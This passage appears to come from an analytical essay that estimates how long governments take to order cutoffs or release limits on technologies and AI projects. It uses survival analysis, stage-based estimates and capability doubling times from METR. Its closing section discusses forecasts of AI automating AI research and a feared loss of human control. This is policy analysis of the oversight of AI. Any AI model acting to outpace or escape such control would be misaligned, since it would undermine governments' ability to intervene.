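| Texas pauses large grid connections | 54 | no single event | |
| Italy locks down | 69 | 17 | |
| US letter on Nvidia's H20 chip | 70 | no single event | |
| UK locks down | 86 | 21 | |
| US freezes Russian reserves | 118 | 4 | |
| Italy blocks ChatGPT | at most 120 | 10 | |
| China grounds the 737 MAX | 133 | under 1 | |
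| US grounds the 737 MAX | 135 | 3.5 | yes |
| US orders all aircraft to land | 229 | about an hour | |
| Dutch minister intervenes at Nexperia | 302 | 1 | yes |
| Netherlands first cuts Groningen gas | about 360 | no single event | yes |
| US bans short selling of financial shares | 406 | 3 | |
| US letter on Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips | 505 | no single event | yes |
| US restricts remote use of advanced chips | about 730 | 18 | |
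| US cuts Huawei off from foreign-made chips | 916 | no single event | yes |
| US pauses virus research funding | about 1,030 | about 120 | yes |
| US bans CFCs in most spray cans | about 1,370 | no trigger event | yes |
| Hesse shuts two reactors | no specific warning | 7 | |
| Australia, after the Medicare access | 82+ | 82+ | yes |
| US, after the Hugging Face break-in | 138+ | 138+ | yes |
| US, after the attack on the USS Cole | 334+ | 334+ | |

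### Counting the cases that are still waiting

Leaving out the three unfinished cases would make governments look faster than they are, because slow cases are the most likely to be unfinished. Recording the Hugging Face break-in as a 138-day delay would also understate the wait, since any order will come later than that. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a solution in 1958, which medical researchers use for trials that end while some patients are still alive. Each unfinished case counts as waiting until the last day on which anyone observed it, and is not counted after that.

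For each day *t* on which an order came, divide the number of orders by the number of cases still waiting just before it, and subtract the result from one. The share still without an order is the running product of these factors:

share without an order = (1 − orders at *t*₁ / cases waiting at *t*₁) × (1 − orders at *t*₂ / cases waiting at *t*₂) × …

The sample consists of ten cases in which the target was a company, a laboratory or an industry and informed people disputed the danger. It has only one order per danger, so it includes the American grounding of the 737 MAX but not the Chinese one.

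| Day | Cases waiting | Orders | Factor | Share still without an order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90.0% |
| 135 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 78.8% |
| 302 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 65.6% |
| 360 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 52.5% |
| 505 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 39.4% |
| 916 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 26.3% |
| 1,030 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 13.1% |
| 1,370 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The number of cases still waiting for an order drops from ten to eight by day 135 because Anthropic received its order on day 10 and the Australian case left the count on day 82. The Hugging Face case leaves on day 138.

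The share falls below half at 505 days, so that is the median delay. Leaving out the two unfinished cases would have given about 430 days, and treating both governments as if they had issued an order on 1 December would have given 331.

With only ten cases, the share still without an order after a year could be anywhere from about 18 to 87 percent, by Greenwood's formula. The same calculation on all 23 rows with a dated first warning gives a median of 229 days, partly because those rows add lockdowns and travel bans. The 18 rows with a trigger event have a median of four days, which is too low to use as a forecast because most shocks that led to no order went unrecorded.

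The method also assumes that a case that drops out was as likely to get an order later as the cases that stayed. OpenAI had already stopped much of the work an order would have stopped, so it was probably less likely to get one. This would make the true delay somewhat longer than the calculated one.

### How the choice of cases changes the answer

People remember quick orders, so a sample drawn from memory understates the delay. The 2001 landing order, the short-selling ban, the American grounding of the 737 MAX and the June 2026 letter to Anthropic came a median of two days after the trigger event, but 182 days after the first warning. A sample of hazards that turned out to be real, such as asbestos and leaded petrol, overstates the delay. Removing the two slowest cases, on virus research and CFCs, from the sample of ten lowers its median from 505 days to 360.

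Mixing the two columns causes a larger error. Comparing Anthropic's one day with Huawei's 916 makes the Commerce Department seem 900 times faster than it was. Counting from the first warning in both cases gives a ratio of about 92, and much of that reflects the difference between switching off two models and cutting off a company's chips.

Removing the Anthropic case from the sample leaves the median at 505 days, but the share of cases with an order within a month drops from 10 percent to zero. That case, from June 2026, is therefore the sample's only evidence that a government can act against a company within a month when the danger is in dispute. A forecast based on it alone would treat the fastest case in ten as typical.

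Governments also reverse orders. Commerce withdrew the Anthropic restrictions after 18 days, and the Dutch minister suspended his Nexperia order after 50. Neither case has yet produced an order that lasted at least three months, 182 and 729 days respectively after the first warning. If the delay is measured until such an order, the sample's median is 916 days.

### When no order ever comes

Some warnings never lead to an order, so the estimate needs two parts:

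P(order by *t*) = (1 − *c*) × *F*(*t*)

Here *c* is the chance that no order ever comes, and *F*(*t*) is the share of eventual orders that governments have issued by day *t*. Suppose *c* is 60 percent and half of all eventual orders come within 240 days. The chance of an order by day 240 is then 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent. If *c* is above 50 percent, the chance of an order stays below 50 percent no matter how much time passes.

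The sample can't be used to estimate *c*. If many cases never led to an order, the share without one would level off at *c*, but here it falls to zero because the longest case happened to end with an order. Most cases in the large table were also included because an order came. So *c* has to come from judgment about whether the alarm in the particular case is likely to prove false, whether officials have a suitable power, and whether they want to use it.

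A company can also prevent an order by agreeing to restrictions, as OpenAI did when it limited the release of GPT-5.6. Sam Altman disliked "the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, but OpenAI complied without an order, so the case belongs in *c*. Someone who wants to know when a dangerous system will stop should estimate the chance of a voluntary pause separately and add it back.

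The formula also shows how much a long wait without an order lowers the chance of one. Suppose that *c* is 60 percent, so the chance of an order at some point is 40 percent, and that a fifth of eventual orders come within 138 days. After 138 days without an order, the chance falls to 0.32 / (0.60 + 0.32), or about 35 percent. The lack of an order since July is therefore only weak evidence that there will never be one over the break-ins.

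### Three estimates

The record covers many kinds of danger, so it helps to build a second estimate from the stages of the decision. Decision time starts at the first warning, after the first two of the five stages, so three remain to estimate. The figures below are illustrative. Each stage has a middle, low and high length in days, listed in that order. About one case in ten should fall below the low value, and one in ten above the high value.

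| | Release limit on a domestic lab, willing minister | Supply cutoff, domestic lab that disputes the evidence | Supply cutoff, foreign project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the warning | 10 (2–30) | 150 (20–400) | 90 (10–400) |
| Find a legal power | 2 (0–10) | 75 (5–300) | 10 (1–30) |
| Draft, clear and sign | 1 (0–4) | 15 (2–30) | 50 (1–300) |
| **Total** | **13 (5–35)** | **240 (90–580)** | **150 (55–550)** |
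| Chance of no order, *c* | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of an order by the low total | 7% | 4% | 6% |
| … by the middle total | 35% | 20% | 30% |
| … by the high total | 63% | 36% | 54% |

The middle total is the sum of the middle values. The high total is the middle total plus a combined gap, found by squaring the gap between the middle and high values in each stage, adding the squares and taking the square root. Adding up the high values would exaggerate the range, since the stages are unlikely to all go badly at once. For the domestic cutoff, the gaps are 250, 225 and 15 days, which combine to about 337, so the high total is about 580 days instead of 730. The low total is found the same way, by subtracting the combined gap between the middle and low values.

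The true range is wider than this shortcut gives, because the shortcut assumes that the stages are independent and they aren't quite. A minister who doubts the evidence, for example, will also ask her lawyers for more. The middle total is probably a little low too, since delays tend to exceed estimates by more than they fall short of them.

**The release limit.** The talks that settled the technical dispute over Fable 5 took 18 days, but a willing minister could sign before such talks end, as Howard Lutnick did. Allowing ten days for accepting the warning leaves time for some testing. Finding a legal power and drafting the order should go faster than in June, because the Commerce Department now has a letter to copy. That letter gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, so a similar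 order should be quick to write. The 30 percent chance of no order mostly reflects the possibility that companies agree to a request instead.

**The domestic cutoff.** The FAA had the power to ground the 737 MAX from the start, so it spent nearly all of its 135 days coming to accept the warning, which it did only after a second crash. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that outside inspection would not be much faster. METR's researchers worked there from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data and staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). After those 11 weeks, they still thought the company's progress might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its earlier rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers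 on both sides were unsure how to interpret much of it.

Anthropic had invited the inspectors, which a developer fighting a shutdown would not do. Permanent access could save some of this time. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff employee-like access, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), though such access is at the company's discretion.

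The estimate of 75 days for finding a legal power falls between two pieces of evidence. The five quickest emergency laws of 2001 and 2008 took 7 to 45 days, under pressure from a disaster. The AI Kill Switch Act had been before Congress for 131 days by 1 December and had not left committee. The low estimate of five days assumes that officials interpret the Defense Production Act broadly and hope the courts agree.

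If a disaster happened during the wait, officials would probably accept the warning within days. A cutoff would then take about a week if an existing power covered the supplier, and one to six weeks if Congress had to pass a law.

**The foreign cutoff.** Although American officials can restrict a foreign project's chip supply with a letter, the middle value is only three months shorter than for a domestic cutoff. The five foreign supply orders in the large table took 70, 118, 505, 730 and 916 days, a median of 505. The three slowest grew out of a general worry about China. The other two had narrower targets, a single chip and one central bank's reserves. A warning about one named project should lead to a delay closer to those two, but this is a judgment, and someone who gives the record more weight would use a longer figure.

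The estimate allows 50 days for clearing and signing because of trade diplomacy. The Commerce Department added nobody to its Entity List for about nine months during a truce with China. A negotiator could delay an order for the whole of such a truce, or give it up as a concession.

### From days to doublings

A delay in days is a poor measure of how much more capable the project becomes while officials decide. One common measure of capability is the 50 percent time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time human experts take to complete tasks at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

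In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, down from 165 days on an older set of tasks. If we round this to four months, or 120 days, the number of doublings is the delay in days divided by 120.

Newer evidence is mixed. If time horizons at Anthropic speed up in proportion to METR's central estimate for the company, they would double in about two months, and the range of 1.3 to 3 times would give a doubling time between three months and six weeks. But the estimate comes from a different index, which covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. In a METR update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

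In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam argues that benchmarks greatly overstate how long a task AI can handle and how fast that length is growing. Using company data, he finds that AI agents succeed 80 percent of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are more than 30 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than expected from the trend.

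At lower success rates, growth has been faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 23 percent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 35 percent of its four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. The length of task they could complete at a given success rate in that range therefore more than doubled in seven months. The table uses a doubling time of seven months as the slow case.

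| Delay | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 13 days (release limit) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 6 weeks | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| 150 days (foreign cutoff) | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.7 |
| 6 months | 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 240 days (domestic cutoff) | 4 | 2 | 1.1 |

Two doublings mean tasks four times as long, and four mean tasks 16 times as long. A release limit therefore applies to nearly the same system that set off the warning, whereas a domestic cutoff would probably apply to a much more capable successor. The evidence also goes out of date, because testers would be arguing about a model that the company had already replaced. Eleven weeks of inspection equal about 0.6 of a doubling if the doubling time is four months, and 1.3 if it is two months. These figures assume that the project keeps improving, so a voluntary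 pause during the argument would reduce them.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human completion times included. Doubling times moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It is therefore safer to say that a project's horizon will double twice during a delay than to name the length of task it will reach by the end.

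Doublings also vary in difficulty, and they don't convert directly into harm. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with task length, so the unevenness matters less for the longest tasks, which are the relevant ones here.

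### What published forecasts leave out

No widely cited forecast seems to estimate how long a government would take to order a cutoff. Forecasters have mostly estimated when AI will reach some level of ability. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, news of a dangerous system leaks, and a committee of officials and company leaders decides within weeks whether to slow down. But the scenario is fictional, and the developer is already part of the committee.

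After METR's report on Anthropic, the same group shortened its forecasts. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes the update, in which every forecaster expected an AI that could take over AI research to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The forecasts therefore assume that governments and companies don't intervene, so a reader can't use them to predict whether anyone would. Mowshowitz thinks such a system is somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027.

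Eli Lifland, a member of the AI Futures Project, fears that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. On the illustrative figures, the chance that a government has ordered a binding cutoff against a domestic developer that disputes the evidence is 4 percent after three months and 20 to 36 percent after a year. If Lifland is right, such an order would most likely come too late or never.

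According to Mother Jones, the consensus among people who worry about extreme risks is that the danger is more likely to be a few years away than a few months. In that case, governments would usually have time for an eight-month decision, but the 60 percent chance that they never give the order would matter much more.
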